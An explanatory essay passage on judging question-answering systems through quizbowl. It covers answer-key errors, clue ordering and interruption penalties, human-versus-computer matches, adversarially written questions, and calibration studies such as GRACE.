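Bad marking can also make systems appear to improve when they haven't. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger looked at 100 questions on which a newer system had beaten an older one on SQuAD. About two thirds of these wins were spurious, mostly because the two answers were essentially the same. Trivia tournaments deal with such cases by listing acceptable answers in advance and letting players protest.

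The difficulty of the questions also matters. A question that both systems always get right, or both always get wrong, can't help to rank them. In one of Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's simulations, testers needed 2,500 questions to separate two systems reliably when every question was useful, and 15,000 when three quarters of the questions were too easy, too hard or wrongly marked.

Their advice also suggests playing the test before publishing it. A person who tried SQuAD would soon notice that some questions contain a phrase such as "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom", which lets them find the third country by searching the paragraph for those words.

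SimpleQA, released four years later, follows their advice on ambiguity, but it has 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, which suggests that it wasn't much fun to play.

### How quizbowl works

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger use quizbowl as their model of good design. Each quizbowl question is a series of clues that run from obscure to easy, and players may interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A player can therefore win by needing fewer clues. In *Jeopardy!*, when several players know the answer, who gets to give it often depends on the buzzer.

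Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, give this example, shortened here:

| Clue | What a player needs to know |
|---|---|
| At the premiere, the librettist played a character whose dying wish is for a glass of wine | Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto and played Papageno |
| That character rings bells to summon his love | Papageno's part in the story |
| A man who falsely claims to have killed a serpent gets a padlock on his mouth | The start of the opera |
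| Tamino must pass a series of tests | The hero's name |
| Mozart named this opera after an enchanted woodwind instrument | The title, *The Magic Flute* |

An ordinary trivia test might give only the last clue, so someone who has merely heard of the opera would get the same mark as someone who has studied it. In quizbowl, the person who has studied it can answer four clues earlier.

In the usual rules, a right answer earns 10 points. A wrong interruption costs 5 and bars the whole team from trying again. If a player has a probability c of being right, interrupting earns on average

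10 × c − 5 × (1 − c) = 15c − 5

points, which is positive when c is above one third. But a player who can wait for another clue should often do so. Suppose a player is 45% sure of *The Magic Flute* after the second clue and expects to be 70% sure after the third. Interrupting now is worth 1.75 points, and interrupting after the next clue is worth 5.5, if nobody else has answered by then. Counting only the player's own points, waiting is better unless the other team has more than about a 68% chance of getting in first with the right answer.

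A good player therefore needs knowledge, a calibrated sense of how likely their current guess is to be right, and some idea of how good their opponents are. As with an open rubric, everyone knows the penalty for a mistake in advance.

### Matches between people and computers

Boyd-Graber and other researchers built a quizbowl system called QANTA and tested it against strong human players. Studio Ousia, a Japanese company, built a rival system.

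| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | QANTA | Tied 200–200 with a human team |
| October 2015 | QANTA | Beat Ken Jennings 300–160 |
| 2016 | QANTA | Lost 145–345 to a human team |
| 2017 | QANTA, redesigned | Beat a human team 260–215 |
| December 2017 | Studio Ousia | Beat a human team 425–200 |
| December 2018 | Several | Human teams won |

(Rodriguez and colleagues list most of these matches. The score of the tie comes from The Diamondback, a student newspaper, and the Jennings score from UMIACS's *Computerized Question-Answering System Built by UMD, UC Boulder Bests “Jeopardy!” Champion* (2015). Boyd-Graber (2017) announced the 425–200 result to the competitors, and QANTA's *Competitions* page covers the 2018 event.)

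These were single exhibition games with different opponents, so they are weak evidence about whether computers of the time were better than people. They also don't show how the computers won. QANTA had learned which words tend to go with which answers. *What Is … a Research-Inspired Route to “Jeopardy!”?* (Levin, 2018) explains that QANTA could connect the name Ignaz Pleyel with Brahms, but would fail if the question described Pleyel as "a 19th-century pianist and composer" instead.

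### Questions written to fool computers

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2018) used such weaknesses to make harder tests. They built a program that showed trivia writers a computer's guesses as they wrote and highlighted the words that gave the answer away. In a question about *Madama Butterfly*, it highlighted the title of the aria "Un Bel Di". The writer could then rephrase the clue. One writer asked for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. The answer is 450, but a model answered "Battle of Thermopylae".

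The writers produced 651 questions. After hearing all the clues, one model got 54.1% of ordinary questions right, but only 32.4% of the new ones. Experienced human players got 89.7% of a sample of the new questions right, compared with 84.2% of ordinary ones, and answered the new ones earlier. So the new questions weren't simply harder or more confusing, although the human comparison used only 60 questions of each kind.

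These results are now out of date. By 2025, GPT-4 was getting 80% right on a later set of questions written in this way, after being given only 60% of the clues. Adversarial questions can expose a shortcut, but they need replacing as models improve. Like SimpleQA's questions, they also produce lower scores than ordinary questions would.

### GRACE

The GPT-4 figure comes from *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which used quizbowl to compare models' calibration with people's. Expert writers produced 243 new questions with help from a program that showed GPT-3.5's guesses. Then 17 human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B) played 93 matches, 55 of them between people and a model.

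In one question, the early clues described one artwork with a missing object and another showing a Japanese print on a yellow wall. GPT-4o interrupted with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. A human team waited for more clues, answered "Van Gogh self-portraits", and earned 10 points.

This was typical. When players had to guess after every clue, the best models were more accurate than the bottom three quarters of the human players for most of each question. Yet those people usually had a better balance of right and wrong interruptions than the models, and were more likely to interrupt when their guess was right. This is unusually direct evidence that a more accurate player can be worse at deciding when to answer.

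GRACE also measures how harmful a confident mistake could be. For each clue, let c be the model's confidence, let g be 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let h be the share of people who have already answered correctly. The clue then contributes

(1 − h) × g × c

to the model's result. A wrong guess at 80% confidence contributes −0.72 if 10% of people have the answer, but only −0.16 if 80% have it. A mistake thus counts for more when fewer people could have caught it, which brings the test a little closer to the position of someone who asks because they don't know.

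The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the models for two reasons. The researchers encouraged writers to include clues that made GPT-3.5 confidently wrong. They also used older, easier questions to set the confidence threshold at which each model would interrupt, so a badly chosen threshold may explain some of the rash interruptions. All three models are also old now.

A later tournament, described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), had similar results with a wider range of systems. It teamed 23 experienced players with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People were wrong on 20.0% of their interruptions and the AI systems on 29.4%. One system interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it for the rest of the game. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams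 scored more by muting AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. Unlike a list of accuracy scores, a trivia contest can therefore test whether people learn when to rely on a system.

### What better questions can't fix

Careful question writing removes most of the ambiguity and many of the errors in the answer key. Clues ordered from hardest to easiest separate strong players from weak ones, and a penalty for interrupting with a wrong answer gives players a reason to wait.

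The size of that penalty still comes from a game. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes a system entered in the 2026 QANTA contest that interrupted only when its stated confidence was at least 90%. It answered 94.2% of the questions and was right on 72.5% of those, so it was overconfident. Yet it had the highest score on the leaderboard at the time. With a penalty of half a point for each wrong answer, it would earn about 55 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3, which suits someone who wants to be at least 75% sure, the same answers would earn about −9.

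Quizbowl also tests when to answer much more than whether to. The last clue is supposed to be easy enough for nearly everyone, so a player who isn't sure can usually wait. A chatbot asked about an obscure illness gets no such clue, and the best reply may be "I don't know."

Good trivia writing can even make a test less like ordinary use. Real questions are often vague, and Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that systems must cope with this. They suggest giving credit for replies such as "did you mean...", and admit that the trivia community doesn't understand what real users need to find out. Quizbowl writers know the answer before they write the first clue. They could deliberately write questions with false premises or no answer, but players would call those bad questions.
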